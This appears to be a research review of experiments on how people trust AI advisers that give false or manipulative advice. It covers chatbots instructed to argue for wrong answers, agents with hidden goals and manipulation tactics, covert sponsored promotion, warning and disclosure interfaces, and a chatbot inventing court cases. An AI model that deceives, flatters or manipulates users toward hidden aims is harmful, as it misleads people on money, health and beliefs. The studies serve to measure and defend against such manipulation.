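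Whether 61% is too high depends on what people should have concluded from four wrong answers. An adviser guessing at random between two options would get all four questions wrong only one time in sixteen, so people had good reason to think this one was less accurate than guessing. Anyone who thought so should have kept their own answer when the adviser disagreed, which also meant choosing the opposite of what it recommended.

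Following the adviser is over-trust for a person who suspects deception, but it is defensible for someone who began with great faith in the adviser and takes its falsehoods for honest errors. If a confidence of 21% means a 40% chance of being wrong, such a person should switch to the adviser's answer when she thinks the adviser is right more than 60% of the time. If she began, like the less rigid user in the earlier example, as though she had seen nine right answers out of ten, four wrong ones would lower her estimate to nine out of fourteen, or 64%, which is just enough to justify switching.

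Following the adviser's fifth answer also did little harm, because the researchers had made that answer correct for about half the participants. Across all three groups, accuracy on that question was 51% before the conversation and 47% afterwards. But participants do not seem to have picked out the good advice. If anything, the adviser with the worst record changed their confidence more when it argued for a false answer than for a true one.

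Reliance did fall as evidence of the adviser's errors accumulated. When the always-wrong adviser disagreed with participants, it persuaded 56% of them in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth. The figure rose to 61% in the fifth, probably because participants were less confident about that question, not because their trust had recovered. They had felt about 91% confident on the first four questions, and in all four experiments people were easier to persuade when they felt less sure.

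### When nobody exposes the falsehoods

Without feedback, the adviser's record made no difference. An adviser that had been wrong four times persuaded 89% of people, and one that had been right four times persuaded 90%. Although the 89% is higher than the 61%, it does not reflect residual trust, because these participants never learned that the earlier advice was false. Like the people who followed a robot's random advice on drone strikes, they had no track record by which to judge the adviser. Their behaviour shows that a deceiver can keep its influence through repeated false advice if nobody exposes it.

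Participants resisted some of the false claims. In the first four conversations, when the adviser disagreed with them, the always-right adviser persuaded them 83% of the time and the always-wrong one 53%. The gap was similar in the first conversation, before either adviser had a record, so people were probably judging the claims rather than the adviser. Yet when they reached a question they were unsure about, they didn't trust the adviser less because of its earlier false claims. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were confident enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

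Earlier experiments with human advisers had found that people can sometimes recognise a bad adviser without feedback. Most people can tell, for example, that an adviser who dates the American constitution to 1450 knows little history. People also trust advisers who confidently agree with them, which works well if their own opinions are usually right. Jones and colleagues' design largely removed both clues. An answer chosen from two options can't be wildly wrong, and the researchers had picked questions so that half of each participant's confident answers were mistaken.

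A user who asks a chatbot about her own profession would be better able to judge its answers than these students were. But people mostly consult chatbots about things they don't know, and feedback is often slow or ambiguous. Someone who takes bad career advice may not see the result for years, and even then can't tell how much the advice contributed.

### Confident answers and bare hints

The first two experiments took place at different times, so the two groups of students may have differed. In the third, Jones and colleagues randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. They also made it much harder for the adviser to persuade participants on the fifth question. They used the question that each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer, so everyone who switched made a mistake. Fewer than 3%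 of people should have switched by chance.

About half the participants had conversations as before. The others read only a single message telling them which answer was correct, without reasons. The table shows how many switched to the wrong answer on the fifth question.

| Form of advice | Feedback | Adviser had always been right | Adviser had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Yes | 67% | 21% |
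| Conversation | No | 38% | 48% |
| Bare hint | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| Bare hint | No | 19% | 16% |

Random assignment confirmed that feedback mattered. People who got it were much less likely to believe an adviser that had always been wrong. People who didn't get it believed the always-wrong adviser slightly more than the always-right one, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The 21% is also not significantly above chance (p = 0.067). That doesn't mean trust had disappeared, since each group had only about 40 to 60 people and 21% is several times what the formula predicts. GPT-4.5 was also less persuasive because it admitted defeat in 8% of the conversations in this experiment, mostly in the fifth, where it had to argue against people who were both confident and correct. It might have persuaded more of them if it had conceded less often.

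Even so, 21% is far below the 61% who followed an equally bad adviser when they were unsure. People who know that a chatbot has misled them seem to keep relying on it mainly when they have no firm opinion of their own. This fits the idea that people follow advice they doubt when they have no good alternative, but the two groups also answered different questions, which may explain some of the difference.

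A chatbot could deceive people more effectively by giving accurate advice before giving false advice. The adviser that had always been right talked 67% of people out of a correct answer they were almost certain of, after feedback confirmed that its four earlier answers were right. The robot in the card game used the same strategy, giving nine good tips and then a ruinous one. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in chatbots starts high and is lost rather than gained, because persuasion did not clearly rise between the first conversation and the last. But an equally accurate adviser persuaded only 38% when people received no feedback, which suggests that confirmed successes can add to trust when people have strong opinions of their own.

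Conversations were more persuasive than bare hints overall, at 42% against 17%. But with feedback, a bad record cut the odds of persuasion about eightfold in conversation and about fivefold for hints, and these two reductions were not reliably different. Arguments seem to add to an adviser's influence without cancelling the effect of a bad record. The researchers didn't try bare hints on questions that people were unsure about, so arguments could still explain much of the 61%.

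Across the experiments, people were more likely to agree with a chatbot that complimented their intelligence, even when it did so in its first message. This is only a correlation, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to receive compliments.

### Human advisers and AI advisers

In the fourth experiment, the adviser was either GPT-5 (a later OpenAI model) or another participant who had received the same instructions. The 263 people who received advice were adults in the United States, recruited online, and all were given feedback. Their adviser had been right in either all or half of the first four conversations. They felt about 90% confident in their answers to the fifth question, but only half had answered it correctly.

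An AI adviser persuaded 90% of people on this question if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Across all five conversations, including those in which the adviser agreed with them, people ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65%.

Among people whose adviser was right half the time, the AI's success at persuading them when it disagreed fell from 74% in the first conversation to 55% in the last, while the human's fell from 50% to 45%. The AI was still more influential at the end because it had started with more influence, but its larger drop suggests that people forgive a machine's falsehoods less readily than a person's.

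Participants did not know whether their adviser was a human or an AI. Nearly all of those talking to the AI guessed correctly, while those talking to a human were split almost evenly, but believing the adviser was human made little difference to how persuaded they were. The advisers' messages probably mattered more. The AI's were about four times as long as the humans'. Human advisers also undermined correct answers with bad reasons. When they argued for the truth, 35% of their conversations contained a false statement, such as that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall, compared with about 5% of the AI's. People may therefore have had some reason to doubt a human adviser even after the feedback showed that the adviser had been right.

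The human advisers were also poor liars. On the fifth question, they persuaded 65% of people when they argued for the truth and 33% when they argued for a falsehood. Their lowest rate was 26%, when they argued for a false answer they had rejected at the start. The AI persuaded 78% with the truth and 63% with a falsehood, a difference that was just short of statistically significant. People who are used to noticing when a friend argues without conviction may find that skill much less useful when a chatbot lies to them.

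### Whether people suspected a lie

After the last conversation, participants rated two possible reasons for false statements from 1 to 7: that the adviser had made errors or had incorrect information, and that someone had intentionally instructed it to argue for a wrong answer. In the first experiment, people whose adviser had always been wrong gave average ratings of 5.7 to error and 5.9 to deliberate instruction. Those whose adviser had always been right gave average ratings of 4.3 and 4.2.

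Jones and colleagues take this as evidence that people are poor at distinguishing ignorance from malice. The ratings do show that participants failed to settle on the true explanation, but they couldn't have determined it from the feedback, which showed only that an answer was wrong. They also rated deliberate deception as more likely when the adviser had done worse, so they could consider the possibility, at least once a questionnaire had raised it. This is some evidence against the idea that people go on trusting a lying machine simply because deception never occurs to them. It is compatible with a weaker version, in which people consider deception but can't rule out an innocent fault.

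Distrust did not always lead people to reject the advice. In the same experiment, people with the always-wrong adviser rated their likelihood of following it in a real situation at only 2.5 out of 7, although 61% of them had just followed it. The timing may explain part of this gap, because they gave the rating after learning whether the fifth answer was right, and some had just been misled again. The second experiment avoids this problem because nobody received feedback. Participants there said the always-wrong adviser had made incorrect statements more often than the always-right one (4.0 against 3.0), yet they followed both equally.

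In a pilot for *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025), some participants followed a chatbot's cybersecurity advice despite doubting it. Another participant, who received poor navigation advice and then incorrect advice about passwords, said their trust was "shattered" and that they immediately stopped trusting the chatbot at all. A pilot can't show how common either reaction is, but an average such as 61% could easily conceal both.

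Self-rated expertise in physics, logic or probability did not protect Jones and colleagues' participants from being persuaded by false arguments. Participants who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade, by about four percentage points for each standard deviation on the questionnaire measuring that trait. Resisting a fluent false argument may depend more on being willing to work through it than on having studied the subject.

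### Real money and longer experience

The students in these experiments earned nothing for correct answers and could stop a conversation after two messages from the adviser, so some may have agreed with the chatbot to get the task over with. They also had only four chances to learn about the chatbot, all in one session. OpenAI has since retired GPT-4.5, and GPT-5 argued somewhat differently, flattering people much less and never conceding in 702 conversations. Other experiments from 2026 help show how much the low stakes and short experience matter.

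Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people reasoning puzzles and a chatbot they could consult. Hidden instructions made the chatbot right on some puzzles and wrong on others. In their third experiment, with 450 people, one group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. The other group received neither money nor feedback.

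When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, those who received pay and feedback rejected its answer 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often (92% against 88%), so they had become better at telling good advice from bad, but they still accepted most of the wrong answers. Jones and colleagues also found that feedback reduces reliance on false advice without eliminating it. Because the same group received both the pay and the feedback, the effects of the two can't be separated. The rejection rate also excludes puzzles for which people didn't open the chatbot, including any where they had given up on it.

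Some continued reliance on this chatbot made sense because it was sometimes right. A mistake was no reason to reject its next answer automatically. It was better to check each answer, which people could do because the puzzles contained all the information they needed. Shaw and Nave's results are therefore better evidence of how carefully people check an unreliable adviser than of how they treat one they have found to give consistently false advice.

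Money by itself seems to help less. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, which their AI nearly always got wrong. In one experiment with 812 people, some gained ten cents for each correct answer and lost ten for each wrong one, but could say "I don't know" without losing money. With money at stake, those who could ask the AI did so for 4.9 of the six questions on average, compared with 5.4 without. In a later experiment that reminded people of the stakes before every question, the figures were 4.5 and 5.3.

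With money at stake in the first of these experiments, people with access to the AI answered only 17% of the questions correctly, compared with 33% for people without it. Those with the AI said "I don't know" to 2% of the questions. They would have lost about six cents per question on average, while admitting ignorance would have cost them nothing. Marcoccia and colleagues studied people's willingness to admit ignorance, not what they do after catching an AI in a falsehood, so the results don't measure residual trust. They do suggest that Jones and colleagues would still have found substantial reliance if they had paid small sums for accuracy, although a ten-cent stake is far smaller than the stakes of a medical diagnosis.

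Longer experience with feedback helps much more. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people a brief animation of coloured dots, followed by an AI's judgement of which colour was most common and how confident it was. Participants had to say whether the AI was right, and they learned the answer immediately. The colours were actually equally common, so participants could succeed only by learning what the AI's confidence meant. One group saw an AI that claimed more confidence than its accuracy warranted. They judged it correctly 55% of the time in the first ten of 50 rounds and 87% of the time in the last ten.

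Another group had an AI that was more often wrong when it sounded sure, much as a deceiver might be most emphatic when lying. This group improved from 42% to 69%, but 44% of its members never learned the pattern well, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups. Li and Steyvers estimate that those who failed mostly ended up ignoring the AI's confidence instead of learning to take it as a bad sign.

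These results are more encouraging than Jones and colleagues', partly because people had 50 rounds to learn from instead of four. The task also made learning easier because the AI gave no arguments and people had to say in every round whether it was right or wrong, which reminded them to doubt it. Jones and colleagues' participants had to answer a physics question while a chatbot argued with them, and had to remember for themselves that it had been wrong before.

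## Experiments on telling people that an AI is manipulating them

Jones and colleagues' students learned that their chatbot's answers were wrong, but not that anyone had instructed it to mislead them. Other researchers have told people that an AI is trying to steer them, without first letting them catch it in a falsehood. If such warnings work, they could protect people in ordinary use, where they seldom find out whether an AI's answers were right, which is how the students learned to doubt their chatbot.

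A warning can be about AI in general, the particular system someone is using, or a single message. Any of these could make people more careful, or could just make them believe less of everything. Suppose someone follows 80% of an AI's good advice and 60% of its bad advice. If a warning lowers the 60% to 30% without changing the 80%, she has become better at telling good advice from bad. If it lowers both figures by 30 percentage points, she just trusts the AI less. Assuming that following bad advice harms her as much as following good advice helps her, this general loss of trust benefits her only if most of the advice is bad.

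### What happens without a warning

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, studied how people fare when nobody tells them that an AI is manipulating them. They gave 233 people imaginary decisions about money or emotional problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an AI agent and rated them again. Some agents tried to help. Others had hidden instructions to promote a harmful option, and some of these also had a list of psychological tactics to use.

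In the financial decisions, people switched to a harmful option in 61% of cases after talking to an agent with only a hidden goal, compared with 28% after talking to a helpful one. (The paper's abstract gives 62% and 36%.) In the emotional decisions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Adding the list of tactics barely changed how often people switched.

Few people seem to have noticed the manipulation. Between 76% and 87% of those who met a manipulative agent found it helpful. In the financial decisions, 13% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive when the agent had only a hidden goal, and 29% did when it also had the list of tactics. In the emotional decisions, fewer than 10% did in either group. The researchers didn't ask about motives directly, so more people may have been suspicious than said so.

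After talking to the helpful agent, people switched to the best option in 32% of financial cases and 28% of emotional ones, compared with 4% to 13% after talking to a manipulative agent. A warning that made people ignore all AI advice would protect them from manipulation but also deprive them of this help.

### Exposing an agent's tactics during the conversation

Smith, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested an interface that pointed out an AI agent's manipulation as it happened. They first asked 488 American adults to rate how true eight statements were, from 0 to 100, and how confident they were in each rating. The statements covered subjects such as overwork, trusting companies with data and using AI for mental health support. Each participant then chose one of the topics they had rated lowest and exchanged seven to ten messages about it with an AI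 agent.

Everyone talked to the same agent, which ran on the language model Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. It had secret instructions to steer people towards a harmful aim related to their topic. For example, it might nudge someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. Before each reply, the agent wrote a plan that participants couldn't see, choosing at most one of 17 tactics, such as flattery or appeals to authority, and one of five hidden incentives. The researchers also instructed it to back off when someone resisted.

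For 238 of the participants, a notice appeared in the middle of the screen after the chatbot's third reply. It warned that the chatbot could be manipulative and named the kind of pressure in the latest reply (emotional, cognitive or social). Tags also appeared under earlier replies that had used a manipulative tactic. After a short tutorial, these participants could open any tagged reply to see the manipulative phrase highlighted, with an explanation of the tactic and the hidden incentive it might serve. A summary modelled on a nutrition label counted the tactics used so far. The other 250 participants had an ordinary chat window.

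Without the disclosure, people's ratings of the statement they had discussed moved an average of 15.3 points in the direction the agent was pushing, compared with 3.3 points (78% less) with it. After adjusting for topic, Smith and colleagues estimated the difference at 12.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 7.9 to 16.3. People can therefore resist an AI without first discovering that it told them something false.

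But besides the opening notice that the agent was misleading them, participants could see which phrases were manipulative and what the agent's goal might be. Smith and colleagues tested all these features together, so the experiment can't show whether the notice alone would have been enough.

The disclosure didn't make most people confront the agent. In about 40% of their messages, they carried on without resisting, and in fewer than 5% they challenged its motives. They were about six times as likely to dispute what it told them as to challenge its motives. Those who resisted least tended to move furthest towards the agent's aim, although this may be because people who found the advice convincing had less reason to object.

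### Lower opinions of the agent than of its advice

Smith and colleagues also compared how the two groups rated the agent, using an effect size called $d$. This is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers vary:

$$d = \frac{\text{average with disclosure} - \text{average without disclosure}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

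On a seven-point scale, people rated the agent's ethics at 2.81 on average with the disclosure and 4.59 without it. The standard deviation was about 2.1, so $d$ is −1.78 divided by 2.1, or −0.85. If ratings follow a bell curve, there is about a 73% chance that a randomly chosen person who saw the disclosure would rate the agent as less ethical than a randomly chosen person who didn't, compared with 50% if the disclosure had made no difference.

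The effect on ratings of the agent's intentions was almost the same, at −0.84. But the effect on people's intention to act on its advice was only −0.52, which corresponds to 64%. Their average rating of that intention fell from 4.24 to 3.23 out of 7. The effect on ratings of the agent's capability was also −0.52, so people may have based their plans partly on how competent they thought it was.

The smaller effect on planned reliance may be reasonable, because the question was whether people would act on at least some of the advice, and an agent with a harmful aim can still give some harmless suggestions. Also, nobody checked whether people did what they said they planned to do.

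### When both groups knew about the hidden incentive

After these ratings, the researchers told all participants that the agent had used manipulative tactics and what its hidden incentive was. Participants then rated the advice again. The table shows the average ratings out of 7, before and after.

| Rating of the advice | No disclosure, before | No disclosure, after | Disclosure, before | Disclosure, after |
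|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 4.91 | 3.93 | 3.76 | 3.15 |
| Well-rounded | 4.54 | 3.66 | 3.20 | 2.73 |
| Biased | 4.30 | 5.28 | 5.55 | 5.85 |
| Helpful | 4.74 | 4.09 | 3.70 | 3.29 |
| Would act on at least some of it | 4.24 | 3.63 | 3.23 | 2.81 |

People who had talked to the agent without the disclosure changed their ratings of accuracy, balance and bias more than the group that had received it, since most of what was revealed was new to them. But they still rated the advice more favorably than the other group did on every measure. Their willingness to act on it was 3.63, still higher than the other group's 3.23 from before the revelation.

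These participants still had some trust in the agent after being told explicitly that it was manipulative. The agent had already moved their beliefs by 15 points, so its advice may have seemed reasonable even when they knew its purpose. They had also rated the same advice a few minutes earlier and may have wanted to be consistent. Participants didn't rate the original statement again, so it's unclear how much of the change in belief remained.

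Trust in AI assistants in general also fell in both groups. For instance, agreement that assistants are honest about their intentions fell from 5.03 to 4.52 without the disclosure and from 4.83 to 4.26 with it. Agreement that assistants have their users' best interests in mind fell clearly only among people who had seen the disclosure.

All the participants met a manipulative agent, so the experiment can't show whether people who saw the disclosure would still have accepted honest advice. The interface also took its tags from the agent's own plan, an advantage that a commercial interface would lack. When two of the researchers labelled 100 replies by hand, they agreed only moderately with each other, and an AI classifier's labels hardly matched theirs at all. An interface that had to guess would flag some honest messages and miss some manipulative ones.

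### General warnings and advance training

Labeling a message or chatbot as AI seems to have little effect on how persuasive it is. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about public policies. The messages moved their views by almost ten percentage points on average, and this effect did not differ significantly whether the messages were attributed to an AI, a human expert or nobody.

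Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, found the same in live conversation. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. The chatbot moved attitudes by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and 13.1 with one. Almost everyone who saw the label remembered it, but at least 98% of people in every group knew they were talking to an AI. Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know this, so users may often learn nothing new from being told.

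Warning people about an AI's possible motives works better. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans in total. All participants talked about politics with an AI that tried to change their views. Beforehand, some read that language models make honest mistakes but can also have other motives, and that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate. Across the two experiments, this general warning reduced the change in attitudes by about 46%.

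In the drone experiments, a warning that the robot could be wrong did little to stop people from following it. A warning about motives may do more because it gives people a reason to doubt even a well-argued answer. But the tasks were very different, and Orchinik and Rand didn't test a warning that mentioned only errors.

People's trust in generative AI overall did not fall significantly, which suggests that the warning didn't make them cynical. But this doesn't show that they got better at telling which AIs to trust, because no group talked to an AI that was trying to give balanced information. The topics were also matters of political opinion, which often have no correct answer.

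There is better evidence on this point for training people against manipulation in advance. This training, called prebunking or inoculation, shows people weakened examples of misleading tactics before they meet the real thing. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok et al., 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 people, which found that such training improved discernment without creating general distrust. It also cites five studies in which training helped people recognise emotional manipulation, but helped them tell true from false only when the researchers also prompted them to think about accuracy.

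*A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), whose title gives its main finding, reports an experiment in which Americans rated claims after receiving one of several briefings or none. Some briefings described the strategies behind misinformation, and one only reminded people about accuracy. This design is closer to the right test than an experiment with only a manipulative AI. But rating a fixed claim is easier than dealing with a chatbot, which can answer objections and mix manipulation with useful help.

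### Notices about one system

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr gave a third group the AI label together with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order to conceal its goal. This cut the change in attitudes to 6.3 points, about half the change with the label alone. People in this group also argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative. They wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no notice, so leaving early doesn't explain why they were persuaded less.

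It is less clear whether such a notice works better than a general warning. In their second experiment, Orchinik and Rand gave some people the general warning and also told them which position the AI had been instructed to promote. The combination reduced the change in attitudes by 3.5 points, compared with 3.2 for the general warning alone. Each estimate was uncertain by more than three points either way, so a moderate advantage could have gone undetected.

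A notice about a commercial interest had less effect in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). In this experiment, 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a book to receive from a catalogue in which the researchers had randomly picked a fifth of the books to be sponsored. Sponsored books were chosen by 22% of people using an ordinary search page and 61% of people using a chatbot instructed to promote them. Warning people about the promotion and labelling each promoted book "Sponsored" lowered the chatbot figure to 56%, which was not a significant change.

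People in the political experiments often had an opinion to fall back on when they became suspicious, whereas someone browsing for a book may have had no other choice in mind. A sponsored book could also be good. The researchers had picked these books at random, so the chatbot's promotion was not evidence that a book was good or bad.

Between 30% and 39% of participants in each group kept their book when they could exchange it for a dollar. After they learned which books the chatbot had promoted, that share fell by about five percentage points in the groups it had tried to persuade. Most of those who had wanted their book therefore still wanted it. They kept relying on the chatbot after learning what it had done, but they didn't necessarily trust it too much, because they may simply have liked the book.

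The most direct comparison of honest and possibly deceptive signals comes from *Should Benevolent Deception be Allowed in EHMI* (Liu, Sun and Tian, 2025). In a virtual-reality simulator, 24 drivers turned left across the path of an automated car. A red arrow on the car meant that it would go first, and a green one meant that it would yield. Each driver made the turn once without signals, once with truthful signals, and once with signals that could be false if a model predicted that this would make the crossing safer.

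The researchers told half the drivers in advance that the signals might be false. Those who weren't told rated their trust at 8.3 out of 10 after the drive with truthful signals and 8.1 after the drive with possibly false ones. Those who were told gave ratings of 5.2 and 4.6. The warning lowered trust by about three points after both drives, and it didn't help drivers tell the two apart.

The false signals may have been too rare for anyone to notice. Deception would have improved safety in only 8% of the 484 real encounters that Liu and colleagues used to develop their model, so some drivers may never have come across one. The exact ratings are also uncertain because each group had only 12 drivers.

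Drivers who had received the notice trusted the signals less, and this changed how they drove even when the signals were truthful. They left a longer gap between their car and the automated one, which was safer, but both cars took longer to get through the junction. These drivers were slower with the signals than with no signals at all, though general caution can be worth a delay of a few seconds at a junction.

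### Flags on single messages

A flag on a single message could in principle work better than a notice about the whole system, because it marks only that message as suspect. Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested this with 150 people who used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a presentation. Each conversation contained five manipulative messages among ordinary ones. In one, the chatbot warmly recommended a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than the alternative.

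A separate AI checked each message, and when it detected manipulation, an animated dog barked. Some participants could dismiss the alert, while others had to write a reply before continuing. Two other groups received a briefing on manipulative tactics before they started, and one also had to write an example of a manipulative message.

Without any help, people went along with 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations. Alerts that they could dismiss reduced this to 53.7%. People who had to write a reply went along with 63.0%, which wasn't significantly different from either figure. Neither briefing significantly reduced the rate. Each group had only about 30 people, so the experiment is weak evidence that the other approaches don't work.

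The alerts changed people's behavior more than their awareness of manipulation. Participants could mark any message they thought was manipulative, but 80% never marked one, and those who saw the alerts didn't report being significantly more aware of manipulation. The alerts may have made people more cautious without leading them to decide that a particular message was manipulative.

The compliance figures cover only suggestions that came with manipulation, so it is unclear whether people also rejected more of the chatbot's ordinary suggestions. The 18-point reduction could mean that people got better at telling manipulative suggestions from ordinary ones, or that they trusted all of the chatbot's suggestions less. To find out which, researchers would have to compare how often people with and without alerts accepted good advice from the same chatbot. They would also need to repeat the test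 over weeks, since people tend to stop paying attention to warnings they see often.

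## Surveys and reports from everyday and professional use

Outside the laboratory, people may use the same chatbot for months, and they can lose money, a lawsuit or a job by believing it. Most experiments are shorter and have lower stakes. But everyday use provides no comparison group, because nobody randomly assigns office workers to an honest or a deceptive assistant. Nobody knows what share of the assistant's statements were false, let alone deceptive. Surveys count only the falsehoods that people noticed and remembered, and court records mostly describe lawyers who got caught.

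### Which lies people accept from a robot, and whom they blame

People might keep trusting a machine that lied if they thought someone else was responsible for the lie. *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* offers a rough test of this idea because it asked participants whether anyone besides the robot had behaved deceptively.

In the first of the study's three stories, a household robot tells Maria, who has late-stage Alzheimer's, that her husband will be home soon, although he died about three years ago. In the second, a cleaning robot in a holiday rental records video without the guest's knowledge. In the third, a robot helping carry a couch in a shop says it will feel sore tomorrow, so a worried co-worker gets someone else to take over. Participants rated their approval from −100 to 100.

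| Story | Average approval | Called the robot's behaviour deceptive | Named another deceiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie about the dead husband | 23 | 55% | 21% |
| Secret recording | −75 | 73% | 80% |
| Pretended soreness | −39 | 55% | 25% |

People seem to have cared more about the purpose of the deception than about how deceptive it was. When asked to justify the robot's behaviour, 58% of those who read about Maria mentioned sparing her feelings or preventing harm. Only 24% of those who read about the recording mentioned security or checking the quality of the cleaning, the common justifications for it.

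Nearly 79% of participants named no deceiver other than the robot for the spoken lie, which most resembles false advice. This counts against the idea that people go on trusting the machine because they blame its makers. In the recording story, most participants did blame someone else. Of 161 participants, 111 named the owner or manager of the property and 16 named the programmer. But they didn't excuse the robot, since nearly three-quarters also called its behaviour deceptive.

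The stories may have influenced whom people blamed. The owner of a rental property could obviously benefit from a secret recording, while nobody in Maria's story had much to gain from the lie. A false answer from a commercial chatbot may be more like the recording, because a well-known company provides the chatbot. People's views of responsibility also seem unsettled. In the shop story, 46 people mentioned that the robot was programmed or couldn't deceive, yet 62% of those who believed it was programmed named no other deceiver. The researchers didn't ask whether participants would trust any of the robots afterwards.

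### What people report about false output

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest recent survey to ask about trust, false output and use. It covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. They answered between November 2024 and January 2025, according to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025).

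Of the respondents, 66% used AI regularly and 54% were wary of trusting it. These shares add up to 120%, so at least 20% must have been both regular users and wary. The share who had personally experienced or observed "inaccurate outcomes" from AI was also 54%. Someone could say yes to this after seeing a colleague's chatbot make a mistake, and the question was about a specific application of AI, which might not be the one the person used most.

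The questions for employees who used AI came closer to measuring reliance. Each began "At your work, how often have you…"

| Rest of the question | Never | Rarely | Sometimes to very often |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Relied on AI output without evaluating the information" | 34% | 24% | 42% |
| "Made mistakes in your work due to AI" | 44% | 25% | 31% |
| "Felt you could not complete your work without the help of AI" | 34% | 23% | 43% |

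By the same arithmetic, at least 22% of these employees had both relied on AI output without evaluating it and made mistakes because of AI. But the survey doesn't show which came first. An employee who made a mistake and has checked everything since would give the same answers as one who made a mistake and changed nothing. To measure residual trust, researchers would have to ask what people did after the first mistake they noticed.

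The first row also includes people who had good reason not to check. Someone who asks for ten possible titles for a presentation may accept one without evaluating it, and loses little if it is poor. Gillespie and colleagues call unchecked use complacent, but that word suits a safety calculation much better than a list of titles. The 43% who sometimes felt unable to finish their work without AI may also have kept using it because they had no alternative.

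In the countries the researchers had also surveyed in 2022, people had become less trusting of AI and more worried about it. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that employees' experience of hallucinations (false statements that a language model presents as fact) probably led to "a healthy recalibration" of their trust. This would fit the experiments in which people relied less on a chatbot after learning that its answers were wrong. However, two surveys can't show that false answers caused the change, since AI and its reputation also changed in many other ways between them.

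Wary people in the survey had more confidence in AI's technical ability than in its safety, security and effect on society, which may explain why they keep using it. A person can doubt a company's motives and still expect its chatbot to summarise a report well enough.

### Why growing use does not show over-trust

Americans have been using AI more while their opinion of it has worsened. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026. The Next Web (2026) reports that 49% of them used chatbots, up from about a third in 2024, and that 40% thought AI would make things worse for society. Gallup found that the share of Americans aged 18 to 29 who believed AI does more harm than good rose from 36% in 2025 to 47% in 2026.

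Chatbot use can rise even as people give up on chatbots. Suppose 33 of every 100 adults used them in 2024, and a third of those users stopped after catching one in a falsehood. If 27 other adults then started, 49 would be using chatbots in 2026. The total would have risen by nearly half, although everyone who had detected a falsehood had stopped. A survey that followed the same people could show who had stopped and who had started, but one that only counts users each year can't.

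How much a chatbot's false statements matter also depends on what people use it for. Pew Research Center found that about four in ten adults used chatbots to search for information, while a quarter or fewer mentioned uses such as entertainment, making images or getting medical advice. A false statement in a story written for fun does little harm. Even on a serious subject, someone who uses a chatbot to find a document and then reads it relies on the chatbot only to save time.

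A user who received a false answer from a chatbot in 2024 may now be using a different model under the same brand name, and the old model's record is only weak evidence about the new one. Returning to the chatbot could be sensible if the new model makes fewer errors, but less so if the false answer had served the company's interests, because a more capable model could serve them better.

Some people use systems that they distrust. A British woman told the security company F-Secure (2026) that she doubted a chatbot's reliability because it agreed with her whenever she corrected it. Such comments don't show how common this is.

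How people check answers would be better evidence. BetaNews' *Americans increasingly verify AI chatbot answers using Google or other sources* describes a survey by ChatOn, which makes a chatbot app and so has an interest in the results. In it, 39% of respondents had checked AI-generated information on Google or elsewhere, and 48% had checked answers by asking follow-up questions. Follow-up questions are much less useful if they go to the same chatbot. A New York lawyer checked answers that way in 2023 and was still misled.

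### Lawyers and invented court decisions

Steven Schwartz, a lawyer helping to represent Roberto Mata in an injury suit against the airline Avianca, used ChatGPT for legal research. On March 1, 2023, his colleague filed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. Judge Kevin Castel's sanctions order in *Mata v. Avianca*, issued that June, records what the lawyers knew and when.

Two weeks after the filing, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find several of the decisions. In April, the judge ordered Mata's lawyers to provide copies. Schwartz went back to ChatGPT for the text, and his colleague filed what it produced. Schwartz had also asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real and whether the others were fake. It replied that they were real and that he could find them in standard legal databases.

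That reply should hardly have changed his mind. The value of a "yes" depends on how much more often the chatbot would give it for a real case than for an invented one:

$$\frac{P(\text{real} \mid \text{yes})}{P(\text{invented} \mid \text{yes})} = \frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{invented})} \times \frac{P(\text{yes} \mid \text{real})}{P(\text{yes} \mid \text{invented})}$$

Suppose that, when asked, ChatGPT would say a case was real for 95% of real cases and 90% of those it had invented. If a lawyer thought a case equally likely to be real or invented, that answer would raise the chance that it was real from 50% to only 51%. If he instead searched a database containing 98% of real decisions and found nothing, the chance would fall to 2%.

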